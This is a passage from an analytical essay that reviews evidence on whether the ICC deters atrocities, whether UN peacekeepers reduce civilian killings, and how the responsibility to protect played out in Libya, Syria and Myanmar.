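
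Buitelaar (2015), in *The ICC and the Prevention of Atrocities*, also warns that governments can use the court as an easy substitute for stronger action, as critics accused the Security Council of doing in Sudan. A referral can do harm, even if it frightens a few commanders, when it replaces troops or sanctions that would have protected people.

### Eastern Congo

Bosco Ntaganda fought for a succession of armed groups in eastern Congo and faced two ICC warrants. The court unsealed the first in April 2008. Later that year, troops under his command massacred about 150 people in the town of Kiwanja, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). In 2009 the Congolese government made him a general in a deal that brought his fighters into the army, and apparently agreed not to arrest him.

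The political scientist Michael Broache interviewed more than fifty current and former members of Congolese armed groups, and about fifty officials, activists and journalists. In OpenGlobalRights' *Beyond deterrence*, he describes what happened after the ICC convicted Thomas Lubanga, Ntaganda's former commander, of using child soldiers in March 2012. Foreign governments and human rights groups renewed their calls for Ntaganda's arrest, and rumours spread that the UN was about to seize him. Some people who reportedly attended meetings with Ntaganda told Broache that he urged his fellow officers to revolt, apparently because he feared arrest. The mutiny grew into a rebel movement called M23, which killed, raped and looted. Dancy notes that the recruitment of children also increased after Lubanga's conviction.

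A year later Ntaganda walked into the US embassy in Rwanda and asked to go to The Hague. He had lost a power struggle within M23 and feared for his life. His rivals had used the warrant against him, arguing that the government would never make a good peace deal with a movement led by a wanted man. More than 750 of his fighters fled to Rwanda, and over 240 others surrendered to the UN. M23 lost his financial networks and collapsed by the end of 2013. Broache thinks the court played only a marginal part in causing the revolt and in defeating it. The failed integration of rebels into the army did more to cause it, and a stronger Congolese army and a new UN combat brigade did more to defeat it.

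Jo and colleagues tried to measure this with an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after an event with a projection of the earlier trend. They estimate that M23 killed about 20 more civilians a month in the months after Ntaganda's second warrant, in July 2012, and about two fewer a month after his surrender. At those rates, it would take years for the lives saved after the surrender to equal those lost after the warrant. But M23 had existed for only about three months before the warrant, so they had very little data from which to project a trend. The surrender also coincided with American and European aid cuts to Rwanda, M23's main backer, and with the arrival of the UN brigade. They control for the number of UN troops and for several other events, but a few months of data are not enough to separate the effects of so many causes.

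Jo and colleagues also examined the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu group with much weaker foreign support. French police arrested one of its leaders, Callixte Mbarushimana, on an ICC warrant in October 2010, and the group then killed far fewer civilians than expected from its earlier trend. The judges later found too little evidence to send him to trial. The arrest may still have weakened the group, but the earlier trend included a peak in 2009, just after a joint Congolese and Rwandan offensive, so the killing would probably have subsided somewhat anyway.

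### Kenya

Kenya joined the ICC in 2005. After a disputed election in December 2007, politicians organised ethnic violence that killed more than 1,000 people and displaced up to 500,000. For *Unpacking the Deterrent Effect of the International Criminal Court*, Dutton and Alleblas interviewed former officials, journalists, academics and activists in Nairobi in 2015 to find out why membership had made no difference. Several said that when Kenya joined, its leaders had not realised that the court could try them. One said Kenyans expected it to deal only with "the worst of the worst", and few thought of themselves that way. The case counts against the idea of social deterrence, because Kenya's dependence on foreign aid and trade should have made its leaders cautious.

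The prosecutor then brought cases against six prominent Kenyans, including Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, whose ethnic communities had fought each other. The next election, in 2013, was relatively peaceful. In OpenGlobalRights' *Lessons from Kenya*, Dutton and Alleblas give two reasons to think the cases contributed to this. First, Kenyatta and Ruto formed an alliance, partly to defeat the court, which eased tension between their supporters. Second, the six were still free because they had received summonses rather than arrest warrants, and an ICC judge had said publicly that the court might issue warrants if the candidates preached hatred.

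Only the judge's warning counts as deterrence. The alliance was a lucky side effect of the cases, which might have made the election more violent if the prosecutor had charged leaders from only one of the two communities. Kenya had also adopted a new constitution in 2010 and reformed its courts, so losing candidates could challenge the result in court instead of in the streets.

The International Criminal Court's cases against Kenyan leaders failed. While the suspects preached peace, witnesses were allegedly bribed, threatened and abducted, and some may have been killed. The prosecutor dropped the charges against Kenyatta, by then Kenya's president, in 2014, and the case against Ruto, his deputy, collapsed in 2016. Dutton and Alleblas found no sign that Kenyan leaders had accepted new norms or wanted to prosecute anyone important at home. Police killed dozens of people after the 2017 election.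 That was far fewer than had died after the 2007 election, but it is hardly evidence of lasting change.

### How perpetrators adapt

A leader who fears punishment can lower his risk without giving up what he gains from killing, for example by hiding evidence. In the autumn of 1995, Bosnian Serb forces dug up mass graves near Srebrenica with heavy machinery and scattered the remains across dozens of smaller sites. In 1999, Serbian police drove the bodies of hundreds of Kosovo Albanians to secret graves inside Serbia. The tribunal later found that Vlastimir Đorđević, a senior police general, had played a leading part in this. These men took the risk of investigation seriously enough to move bodies during a war, but the killing continued.

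Governments also leave killing to militias and deny controlling them, as Serbia did with paramilitaries in Bosnia and Sudan did with the militias in Darfur. Both campaigns began before any international court had jurisdiction, so avoiding prosecution by one can't have been the original reason for using militias. Militias are cheap and know the area. They also make it harder for a prosecutor to link a massacre to a president, so courts give governments one more reason to keep using them.

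Other responses are political. Kenyatta and Ruto campaigned against the ICC as foreign interference, which helped them win in 2013, and then lobbied the UN and the African Union to stop the cases. The trials of Karadžić and the Serbian nationalist Vojislav Šešelj gave both men a platform, and Dancy cites research arguing that this created a "war criminal cult" around them. The Philippines left the ICC after the court began to examine Duterte's drug war, but this did not protect him, because the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a country was a member.

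Some cases end with the suspect still free. Abdallah Banda, a Darfur rebel, faced charges over a 2007 attack on peacekeepers. Anderson (2026), in *Banda*, reports that ICC judges reluctantly let the prosecutor drop the case, and that Banda is now a general in Sudan's army.

### Who responds, when, and for how long

Joining the International Criminal Court (ICC) had no visible effect in Kenya. The court's early involvement in a conflict looks more promising. Violence fell after the referral of Darfur and after the court's statements on Libya, and Jo and colleagues cite work linking the ICC's preliminary examination of Colombia to less violence by the FARC rebels. Unenforced public warrants have the worst record, as killing increased after the first warrants in Darfur and after the second warrant for Ntaganda. Custody works differently, by removing suspects from the conflict.

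One explanation is that a wanted man has no assurance that restraint will help him, whereas the Kenyan suspects knew which actions would lose them their freedom. Another is that prosecutors seek warrants when violence is already getting worse. There are too few cases to rule this out, and researchers tend to choose wars in which a court did something notable.

Organised groups that depend on outsiders who object to atrocities are the most likely to respond to the ICC. Governments in office have usually fought the court instead, by shielding suspects, obstructing investigations or rallying voters. Buitelaar points out that criminals respond to the risk of punishment they perceive. Ntaganda served openly as a general for three years while under an ICC warrant, so other Congolese commanders had little reason to think a warrant would lead to prison.

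The measured effects are also short-term. Hillebrecht measured immediate responses, and Hörtnagl measured effects over 90 days. Among the weakly supported groups that Jo and colleagues studied, the reduction was largest in the first five months after a warrant, at about nine deaths a month, and then shrank. M23 stayed quiet for about eight years, mostly because an army had defeated it. It took up arms again in late 2021 with Rwandan support. Jo and colleagues note that donors have not pressed Rwanda as hard as they did in 2012.

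## Studies and audits of UN peacekeeping

There is stronger evidence that UN peacekeepers save lives than that any court does. Peacekeepers can be present when an atrocity begins, while courts act from a distance and usually afterward. Most studies find that armed UN troops and police reduce killings of civilians by rebels, but have much less effect on killings by governments. But UN auditors found that missions rarely step in once an attack has begun. The missions are also now shrinking for lack of money.

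### Rwanda and Srebrenica

In April 1994 the UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda to oversee a peace agreement between the government and Tutsi-led rebels. Three months earlier, an informant had told their commander, Roméo Dallaire, about hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi, but UN headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons. At the start of the genocide, government soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew the rest of its troops, the best equipped in the force. One Belgian unit abandoned a school in Kigali where some 2,000 people had taken shelter, and militias killed most of them the same day. Two weeks into the genocide, the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. In May it authorised 5,500 troops, but hardly any of the new ones arrived before the rebels won the war in July. The few hundred peacekeepers who stayed helped protect thousands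 of people at a stadium and other places in Kigali.

The Security Council promised to protect Srebrenica but did not provide enough troops to do it. In 1993 it declared the town and five others in Bosnia "safe areas". UN planners estimated that deterring attacks on them would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council authorised 7,600. When the Bosnian Serb army attacked Srebrenica in July 1995, a few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers were there. They never fired directly at the attackers, and the air support they asked for came too late and too weakly to make a difference. The ICJ later ruled that the massacre that followed was a genocide.

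In late 1999, the UN published inquiries into its failures in Rwanda and Srebrenica. The Rwanda inquiry blamed a lack of resources and a lack of will throughout the organisation. The Srebrenica report concluded that the UN had tried to stay neutral and keep a peace that didn't exist. It also concluded that states must use force against a deliberate attempt to expel or murder a people.

The UN first gave a mission a mandate to protect civilians in 1999, in Sierra Leone. In 2000 an expert panel wrote, in what became known as the Brahimi Report, that peacekeepers who see an attack on civilians "should be presumed to be authorized to stop it" as far as they are able (quoted in Blocq 2014, *The Effectiveness of Peacekeeping during Civil War*). Almost every UN mission since has been allowed to use force to protect civilians. Missions also grew, and by 2014 the UN had about 100,000 soldiers and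 police in the field.

### Larger and smaller missions

Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, tested whether the size of a UN mission affects how many civilians are killed. For each month of Africa's civil wars from 1991 to 2008, they recorded how many troops, police and unarmed observers the UN had in the country and how many civilians the warring sides deliberately killed. Many earlier researchers had recorded only whether a mission existed, which treats 200 observers in Burundi the same as 30,000 troops in Somalia.

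Civilian deaths were much lower where the UN had several thousand troops and several hundred police, but higher where it had more observers. Armed groups may see unarmed observers as a sign that the UN will not act, or may rush to gain ground before a stronger force arrives. The link may instead reflect timing, since missions often begin with observers and add troops and then police later, as Hultman told a seminar at the University of Göttingen (2026). Observers may therefore be most numerous, relative to troops, in the violent early months. They may also report killings that nobody would otherwise have recorded. The same sequence could make police look more effective than they are. They appeared more than ten times as effective per person as troops, which Blocq finds puzzling.

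The political scientist Matthew Kocher reanalysed the data in a 2014 working paper and found little evidence that peacekeepers had affected violence against civilians. Chae writes in *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians* that Kocher observed that killing usually declined before peacekeepers arrived. Kocher suggested that armed groups might restrain themselves because they expected a mission. Chae replies that Hultman and colleagues had already allowed for whether the Security Council had voted to send a mission, and that their results held.

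This answers only part of Kocher's objection. Two sides may agree to a ceasefire, and killing may start to fall, before the Council votes to send a mission. Troop numbers would then grow as the peace takes hold, and a decline caused by the ceasefire could appear in a statistical model as an effect of the troops.

The same doubt applies to the team's second study, of deaths in battle between 1992 and 2011. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon report in *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars* that fighting between a government and a rebel group killed about 22 people a month when there were no UN troops and about six when there were 10,000. A war with a UN mission typically involves about five rebel groups, so 10,000 troops would mean about 80 fewer deaths a month. If peacekeepers do reduce the fighting, they may also indirectly prevent mass killing, most of which happens during wars.

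### Around the bases

National totals don't show whether killing fell where the troops were. A 2019 study by Hanne Fjelde, Lisa Hultman and Desirée Nilsson compared areas where UN peacekeepers were based with similar areas that had none. It covered every African mission with a protection mandate from 2000 to 2011. Rebels were less likely to attack civilians where peacekeepers were based, but government forces were not. Missions were also less likely to set up bases where government forces were killing people.

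Hultman and Corsant-Colat (2025), in *Being Present Where It Counts*, caution that bases need enough troops to work and that researchers still disagree about whether peacekeepers stop attacks or merely push them elsewhere. They also cite Bosnia, where the UN force lacked the explicit protection mandate of later missions and there was no local reduction in violence between 1992 and 1995. They add that most of the studies leave out the past decade, when missions have faced harder conditions.

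For their own analysis, Hultman and Corsant-Colat divided African countries with protection missions into squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres and checked whether the UN had opened or reinforced a base in each square in each month from 2012 to 2022. Missions were more likely to do so where armed groups had recently killed more civilians. Missions also responded to killings by governments, but less strongly. The researchers found only 398 reinforcements in the decade, and even in the most violent squares the predicted chance of one in any given month was only a few per cent.

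Selection effects can therefore bias estimates in opposite directions, and a researcher who corrects for one may still miss the other. Within a country, peacekeepers tend to go where killing is worst, which makes them look less effective than they are. Across countries, if Kocher is right, missions often arrive when killing is already falling, which makes them look more effective.

### The rotating seat on the Security Council

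Assigning UN peacekeepers to wars by lottery would avoid both distortions. *The Promise of Peacekeeping* (Carnegie and Mikulaschek, 2020) uses the rotation of African countries on the Security Council as a partial substitute for a lottery.

African countries fill three of the Council's ten elected seats, for terms of two years. West Africa always has one. Central and North Africa take turns with the second, and Eastern and Southern Africa with the third. The presidency of the Council, which gives a member some control over the agenda, also passes to a different member each month in alphabetical order. The argument then has four steps:

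1. Governments want peacekeepers sent to wars near their own borders, because those wars send them refugees and threaten their trade.
2. When a region has a seat, its members have more influence, so wars in that region get more peacekeepers.
3. The seat changes hands on a fixed schedule, so a region does not gain or lose it because killing there has risen or fallen.
4. If fewer civilians die while a region has a seat, and the seat affects killing only by bringing in peacekeepers, then the peacekeepers caused the difference.

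The size of the effect comes from dividing one difference by another:

effect per peacekeeper = (deaths with a seat − deaths without) ÷ (peacekeepers with a seat − peacekeepers without)

Suppose a region's wars average 3,000 peacekeepers and 40 civilian deaths a month when the region has a seat, and 1,000 peacekeepers and 50 deaths when it does not. The extra 2,000 peacekeepers then prevent ten deaths a month, or five for every 1,000 peacekeepers. The study leaves out West Africa because it always has a seat, which makes this comparison impossible.

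The appendix to *The Promise of Peacekeeping* shows how this worked in the Democratic Republic of the Congo:

| Years | Who held the seat | What happened to the UN mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | Gabon, from Central Africa | The Council approved observers within a month of a ceasefire agreement, then set up a regular mission |
| 2000–01 | Tunisia, from North Africa | The Council authorised about 5,000 personnel, but no troops arrived until March 2001 |
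| 2002–03 | Cameroon, from Central Africa | The Council raised the limit to 8,700 and then to 10,800 |

Angola, which borders the Democratic Republic of the Congo, joined the UN Security Council in 2003, representing Southern Africa. The United States was reluctant to pay for a larger mission, but it was also seeking Cameroon's and Angola's votes on invading Iraq.

Carnegie and Mikulaschek found that the additional peacekeepers protected civilians. According to Chae, who cites an earlier version of the study, the effect was greater on killings by rebels than by governments. The study is the best evidence that peacekeepers reduce killing. Carnegie and Mikulaschek also took no part in the earlier studies, several of which have Hultman as an author, although almost everyone in this field uses Uppsala's death counts.

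The fourth step is the weakest. A government with a seat can also press for sanctions or mediation, which might reduce killing without any peacekeepers. Carnegie and Mikulaschek collected data on both, but their effects are hard to separate from those of peacekeeping, as in Congo. In 2002, while Cameroon was on the Council, African leaders brokered a peace agreement between Congo and Rwanda, and Rwanda withdrew its troops. The mission expanded afterward, so the diplomacy may explain part of any later fall in killing.

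Like Dancy's study of courts, this one leaves out the Rwandan genocide. The sample contains about 130,000 civilian deaths between 1989 and 2014, and it excludes 497,000 in Rwanda in 1994. UN troops were in Rwanda at the time, so the estimate describes what peacekeepers usually achieve but omits their worst failure.

The appendix also compares two UN forces in Ituri, a district of eastern Congo. In the spring of 2003, about 700 Uruguayan peacekeepers could protect little more than the UN's own staff and the civilians who fled to its headquarters and the airport. A European force calmed the district's capital over the summer. By November the UN had 4,500 troops in Ituri, with attack helicopters and armoured vehicles. A militia killed 65 civilians soon after the European troops left, and the new UN force responded by deploying across the district faster. After an ambush killed nine peacekeepers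 in 2005, UN troops destroyed a militia headquarters and killed at least 50 fighters, and about 15,000 militia members eventually disarmed. The larger force did better, but it was also better equipped and more willing to fight, so its size alone may not explain the difference.

### What UN auditors found

*Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (UN Office of Internal Oversight Services, 2014) gives a much bleaker picture. The auditors found 507 attacks on civilians in countries with protection missions in the Secretary-General's reports from 2010 to 2013. The missions reported an immediate response to 101 (20%), and even political intervention during an attack counted as a response. The rate was 68% in Abyei, a small area disputed between Sudan and South Sudan, 26% in Congo, and below 10% in South Sudan and Haiti.

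The missions did not respond to any of the ten deadliest attacks, which killed at least 2,200 people in all, while they were happening. Afterwards the missions sent patrols, delivered aid, investigated or met local leaders. In most of the attacks the auditors examined, no peacekeepers were at the scene or reached it in time. When they were there, they almost never used force. Only four missions said they had ever fired a warning shot, and only three had ever shot to kill. Many peacekeepers have died on duty, but UN data suggested that none had died while standing between attackers and civilians.

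The auditors found several reasons why peacekeepers were reluctant to use force. Soldiers in UN missions formally take orders from the UN force commander, but many contingents also consult their own governments, which may forbid them to take risks. Some contingents had ignored orders, and the auditors found no case in which a mission had reported this to the Security Council. Missions need the host government's permission to stay, so they regarded force against its soldiers as unrealistic. Some also thought they were too weak to fight anyone. Peacekeepers feared punishment for using too much force, including prosecution by the ICC. One person said, "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction." Fear of the ICC may therefore have made some soldiers more reluctant to stop atrocities.

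Eight of the ten deadliest attacks came out of fighting between communities, often over land or cattle. The statistical studies mostly exclude such fighting because they count killings by governments and organised armed groups. The audit and the studies therefore partly cover different violence, and a mission can reduce rebel massacres but still fail to stop feuds between neighbouring villages. According to Blocq's summary of her work, Séverine Autesserre found during more than a year of fieldwork in Congo that peacekeepers looked for national solutions to conflicts with local causes.

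The UN combat brigade that helped defeat M23 in 2013 had explicit orders from the Security Council to attack armed groups. The auditors credited this clearer mandate with a decisive change in the Congo mission's willingness to fight. The results have been less impressive for guarding civilians, which is a different task from defeating an armed group. By 2025, armed groups in eastern Congo had again expanded their territory and stepped up their attacks.

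### How troops protect people without fighting

The auditors' 20% is the share of attacks that peacekeepers responded to, so it excludes attacks that their presence prevented. Suppose militias plan 100 attacks near UN bases and call off 80 because they might meet a patrol. If they carry out the other 20 where they expect no resistance, and peacekeepers respond to four, the response rate is 20% even though the mission prevented most of the planned attacks. The auditors also reported that missions had clear success in preventing and reducing harm.

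Militias attack civilians partly because it is safer than attacking soldiers. A nearby patrol makes it less safe, even if the peacekeepers would probably not shoot, because they might call for reinforcements, block the militia's escape or report who was responsible. Larger missions can patrol more roads and are harder for the UN to withdraw, so a militia commander has less hope of outlasting them.

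Peacekeepers can also shelter people in their bases. After civil war broke out in South Sudan in December 2013, some 80,000 people took refuge at UN sites. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Do UN Peacekeepers Stop Atrocities* cites Amnesty International's judgment that this undoubtedly saved many lives, though armed men attacked some of the sites. Sheltering people takes less courage than confronting attackers, but it only helps those close enough to reach a base.

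Mediation can also reduce violence. A UN official at the Göttingen seminar credited the mission in Abyei with cutting violence between communities to almost nothing for a year, though he had an interest in defending the mission. Abyei also had the highest response rate of any mission in the audit, so its peacekeepers may have been more persuasive because people believed they would act.

The presence of peacekeepers deters attacks only as long as armed groups think the peacekeepers might intervene, and failures to intervene can convince those groups that they won't. When M23 rebels captured Goma, the largest city in eastern Congo, in 2012, UN troops in the city did not use force to stop them. The Congo mission told the auditors that scattering troops across small bases had left it living alongside armed groups for 14 years without protecting people. When fighting broke out in South Sudan's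 capital, Juba, in 2016, peacekeepers failed to act decisively and left hundreds of civilians exposed to killing and rape.

Governments have less reason to fear a mission, because they can restrict its movements or expel it. In March 2022 Malian soldiers and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura, while Mali was hosting one of the UN's largest missions. UN investigators published their findings in May 2023. A month later Mali's government told the mission to leave, and it had gone by the end of the year.

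### Fewer peacekeepers

The UN created its last large mission in 2014, in the Central African Republic. Regional organisations and groups of states have since launched more than ten operations, according to Bara's *Protection of Civilians in Partnership Peacekeeping* (2025). She analysed more than 70 African conflicts from 1993 to 2023 to find out whether these forces could replace the UN. UN missions were associated with fewer killings by rebels and other armed groups, as were missions led by the African Union and the European Union, which she analysed together. Other operations made no significant difference to such killings, and adding one alongside a UN mission brought no extra benefit.

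Non-UN missions seemed better at limiting killings by governments. Bara says this still needs a good explanation. Many of these forces fight on the government's side, so governments may face less military pressure and have less reason to attack civilians, or they may listen more to allies than to the UN. Most non-UN missions also rely almost entirely on soldiers, with few of the police and civilian staff who support the UN's work.

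Existing UN missions are short of money. In October 2025 the UN ordered a 25% cut in peacekeepers. By the end of that year, all multilateral peace operations, including those outside the UN, had 78,633 personnel, fewer than the soldiers and police in UN missions alone in 2014. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *UN Peace Operations Gone Broke* reports that the UN entered 2026 with no cash reserve and soon had a shortfall of about $2.07 billion on a peacekeeping budget of $5.26 billion. The center blames late and incomplete payments by the two largest contributors, the United States and China. Missions are closing protection sites even though the Security Council has not changed their mandates.

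It is hard to tell how many deaths a mission's departure causes. Violence often returns after peacekeepers withdraw from an area, but governments may demand their departure just as a conflict is getting worse. In eastern Congo, the UN left South Kivu province in June 2024 at the government's request, and violence there escalated. It also escalated in North Kivu and Ituri, where the peacekeepers stayed, so the withdrawal can't be the main explanation for the rise across the region. The peacekeepers still in Goma did not stop M23, a well-armed force backed by a neighbouring state, from capturing the city in early 2025. M23 also captured Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu, which no longer had UN troops.

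The joint UN and African Union mission in Darfur closed at the end of 2020. Less than three weeks later, an attack on the city of El Geneina and a nearby camp for displaced people killed more than 100 people. When the Rapid Support Forces besieged El Fasher, where the mission had been headquartered, the city had no peacekeepers. But five of the ten deadliest attacks in the audit had happened in Darfur while the mission was there. The mission would probably not have stopped an army with heavy weapons, though its bases might have given some people a place to hide.

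The UN has kept the lessons of Rwanda and Srebrenica in its rules better than in its missions. Its mandates to protect civilians have survived for a quarter of a century, and the evidence suggests that troops who carry them out save lives. But the troops depend on host governments that can expel them and on contributions that a few states can withhold. In 2026 missions are losing troops and closing protection sites without a Security Council vote. The Council had to vote to reduce the force in Rwanda in April 1994, which at least made its members answerable for the decision.

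## The responsibility to protect in Libya, Syria, Myanmar and Sudan

UN peacekeepers need the host government's consent, so they can do little when that government is doing the killing. The responsibility to protect, which UN members endorsed in 2005, is supposed to cover such cases. The Security Council has used it only once to authorise force against the wishes of a functioning government, in Libya in 2011. NATO's campaign there ended with the government's overthrow, and scholars still dispute whether it saved lives. In Syria, Myanmar and Sudan the Council had plenty of warning and did much less.

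### What states agreed to

After Rwanda and Kosovo, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked governments how they could respect sovereignty and still respond to another genocide. In response, Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, led by the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun. The central idea of its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), is that a state's sovereignty includes a duty to protect its own people. When a state is unwilling or unable to do so, the duty passes to other states.

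The commission proposed strict tests for military intervention. Large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing must be under way or imminent. The interveners' main purpose must be to stop it, they must have good reason to think that milder measures would fail, and they must use no more force than necessary. They also need a reasonable chance of succeeding without making matters worse. The commission wanted states to seek the Security Council's approval first, and asked the five permanent members not to veto an intervention with majority support unless their own vital interests were at stake. If the Council still did nothing, the General Assembly could take up the matter, or a regional organisation could act and seek the Council's approval afterwards.

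Governments adopted a much narrower version in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1* (2005). In paragraph 138 each state accepts a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139 states accept a responsibility to help protect people everywhere, through the UN and by peaceful means. If those means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their people, states are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis".

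This wording creates no duty to intervene, because a government that has said only that it is prepared to act case by case can decline every time without breaking its word. Any action must also go through the Council, where each permanent member has a veto. Governments dropped the commission's tests for the use of force, its request that permanent members limit their use of the veto, and its alternatives to acting through the Council. They also gave the Council no power it did not already have under the UN Charter. Hehir, in *Ten Years After The World Summit What Has R2P Achieved?*, therefore says the 2005 text diluted the commission's report and affirmed a discredited status quo.

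Diplomats usually describe the doctrine as three pillars:

1. Each state protects its own population.
2. Other states help it to do so.
3. If it manifestly fails, other states respond more forcefully, using peaceful means first and military force only with the Council's authority.

The pillars do not appear in the 2005 text. Edward Luck, the first UN special adviser on the doctrine, devised them for a 2009 report by the Secretary-General. Bellamy, who worked with Luck, recalls in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *EVAP Episode 47 Alexander Bellamy* (2025) that Luck always presented the pillars as an interpretation, not as something states had agreed to. Evans acknowledges that governments are less comfortable with the third pillar than with the other two.

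### Four cases

| Case | Warning | What the Council did | What permanent members blocked | What followed for civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2011 | Muammar Gaddafi threatened Benghazi as his army approached | Imposed sanctions, then authorised force | Nothing: Russia and China abstained on force | No massacre at Benghazi, but seven more months of war and another civil war from 2014 |
| Syria, 2011–24 | Troops shot protesters from March 2011 | Ordered chemical disarmament and allowed aid in without the government's consent | Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions, ten of them jointly with China | More than 300,000 civilians dead by 2021, on the UN's estimate |
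| Myanmar, 2017 and since 2021 | UN investigators reported probable crimes against humanity in February 2017 | Issued statements and, in 2022, a resolution without sanctions | China resisted a resolution in 2017 | The army killed thousands of Rohingya and drove out most of the rest; civil war followed the 2021 coup |
| Sudan, 2024–25 | Researchers and UN officials raised the alarm about El Fasher for more than a year | Demanded an end to the siege | Russia vetoed a later draft on protecting civilians | The Rapid Support Forces took the city and massacred civilians |

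### Libya

The Security Council reacted to Gaddafi's crackdown unusually fast. On 26 February 2011, eleven days after the protests began, all fifteen members voted for Resolution 1970. The resolution restated Libya's responsibility to protect its people, imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi and his family, and referred the country to the ICC. Gaddafi's army nevertheless retook town after town. On 17 March, as his troops neared Benghazi, a rebel-held city of about 700,000 people, he announced that they would search the city house by house and show no mercy to anyone who resisted, but promised to spare rebels who laid down their arms.

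That evening the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstaining. It authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone, which made a veto more awkward for Russia and China. American, French and British forces began attacking Gaddafi's troops two days later, and NATO soon took command.

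Supporters of the campaign say it prevented a massacre in Benghazi. Kuperman (2013), in *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?*, calls the campaign "a model of failure". In a shorter account, International Security's *Lessons from Libya*, he argues that there was almost no risk of a massacre, because Gaddafi's forces had recaptured several towns without committing one. In Misrata, where the early fighting was worst, 257 of 400,000 inhabitants died in the first seven weeks of the rebellion. Only 30 of the 949 wounded were women or children, far fewer than one would expect if troops had fired at random. In 2016, a British House of Commons committee also questioned the humanitarian case for the campaign.

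The Misrata figures are good evidence against indiscriminate slaughter there, but weaker evidence of what would have happened in Benghazi. Foreign aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces for almost three of those seven weeks, and rebels still held part of Misrata. Counting women and children also overlooks unarmed men. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2012 that Gaddafi's forces had committed crimes against humanity, including murder and enforced disappearance, which is hard to reconcile with Kuperman's claim that they never intentionally targeted civilians.

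Kuperman estimates that the war in Libya had killed about 1,000 people and was nearly over when the intervention began. The war then lasted another seven months and killed at least 7,000 more. He concludes that the intervention made the war about six times longer and at least seven times deadlier.

This multiple depends on how many people would have died if Gaddafi had taken Benghazi. At Misrata's death rate, about 450 would have died, and Kuperman would be right by a wide margin. The intervention saved lives only if the fall of the city and its aftermath, including reprisals and any guerrilla war, would have killed more than 7,000 people. That is 1% of Benghazi's population, or roughly the death toll at Srebrenica. Such a toll was possible, but it would have required far more killing than in any town Gaddafi had recaptured. Kuperman's totals also include fighters, so they do not measure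 how many more civilians died.

Defenders of the intervention reply that without it, Libya might have become another Syria. In *Libya*, a review of a book by Christopher Chivvis, Mulcaire (2014) calls the intervention a good one but not a model one, and rejects the responsibility to protect as a dangerous doctrine. On this view, governments should judge each crisis separately rather than follow a general rule.

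The strongest complaint concerns what NATO did after Benghazi was safe. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power, and that NATO would continue its operations while he remained. NATO attacked retreating troops, and Qatar sent the rebels weapons and soldiers. The rebels repeatedly rejected ceasefire offers. They killed Gaddafi in October, and afterwards expelled 30,000 mostly black residents from the town of Tawergha. The Council had not voted to remove Gaddafi, and Russia and China had let the resolution pass on the understanding that its purpose was limited. One can still argue that removing him was part of protecting civilians, who would have remained in danger as long as he ruled.

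In November 2011 Brazil proposed "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would monitor how states used its permission to use force. The proposal would have addressed the objection directly, but Western governments received it coldly.

### Syria

Russia and China cast their first joint veto on Syria in October 2011, when nearly 3,000 people had died. The draft resolution condemned the government's crackdown and threatened to consider sanctions. Russia's ambassador told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from what NATO had done in Libya. Brazil, India and South Africa abstained.

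Libya probably did not cause most of the vetoes on Syria, though it gave Russia a good argument for them. In February 2012 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that expressly stated it did not authorise military action. The other thirteen Council members, this time including India and South Africa, voted for it. Russia and China had also vetoed drafts on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, years before NATO bombed Libya. Syria was an old Russian ally and hosted a Russian naval base. Later vetoes stopped inquiries into chemical attacks and restricted aid deliveries, though neither the inquiries nor the aid would have opened the way to an invasion.

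Kuperman blames NATO's intervention in Libya for some of the violence in Syria. He argues that it encouraged Syria's peaceful protesters to take up arms in mid-2011 in the hope of being rescued too, and that the rate of killing then rose tenfold. Hope of rescue may have influenced some of them, but the government had been shooting protesters for months, and many of the first armed rebels were soldiers who had deserted. Gaddafi was also still in power at the time and NATO's campaign appeared to have stalled, so Libya was not yet an obvious example to follow.

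The Council did pass dozens of resolutions on Syria. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, it required Syria to give up its chemical weapons. In 2014 it allowed aid convoys to enter rebel areas without the government's permission. Bellamy, who has written a book on the UN's failure in Syria, told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect that the Council had never done either before. He accepts that the measures did not work. For example, Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

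Some of the outside aid may have strengthened the Syrian government. The government blockaded rebel areas but accepted aid in its own, and UN agencies, anxious to reach somebody, delivered huge amounts to the areas it held. According to Bellamy, this aid fed the people under the government's control and left the government free to concentrate on the war. He concludes that only force, or a realistic prospect of military defeat, could have ended the killing, because President Bashar al-Assad believed that his survival depended on controlling the security forces. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

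### Myanmar

Myanmar's army had already attacked Rohingya villages in late 2016, so the UN had months of warning before the much larger campaign of August 2017. In early September the Secretary-General, António Guterres, wrote a rare letter to the Security Council about the danger of a humanitarian catastrophe. Britain and France drafted a resolution, but China resisted it, and in November the Council settled for a statement urging Myanmar to stop using excessive force. By then more than 600,000 people had fled. The Council imposed no arms embargo and did not refer the country to the ICC.

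The UN also had an internal failure that China's opposition cannot explain. An inquiry that Guterres commissioned found in 2019 that some UN staff had wanted to speak out about abuses while others preferred quiet diplomacy to protect development work, and that nobody had imposed a common strategy.

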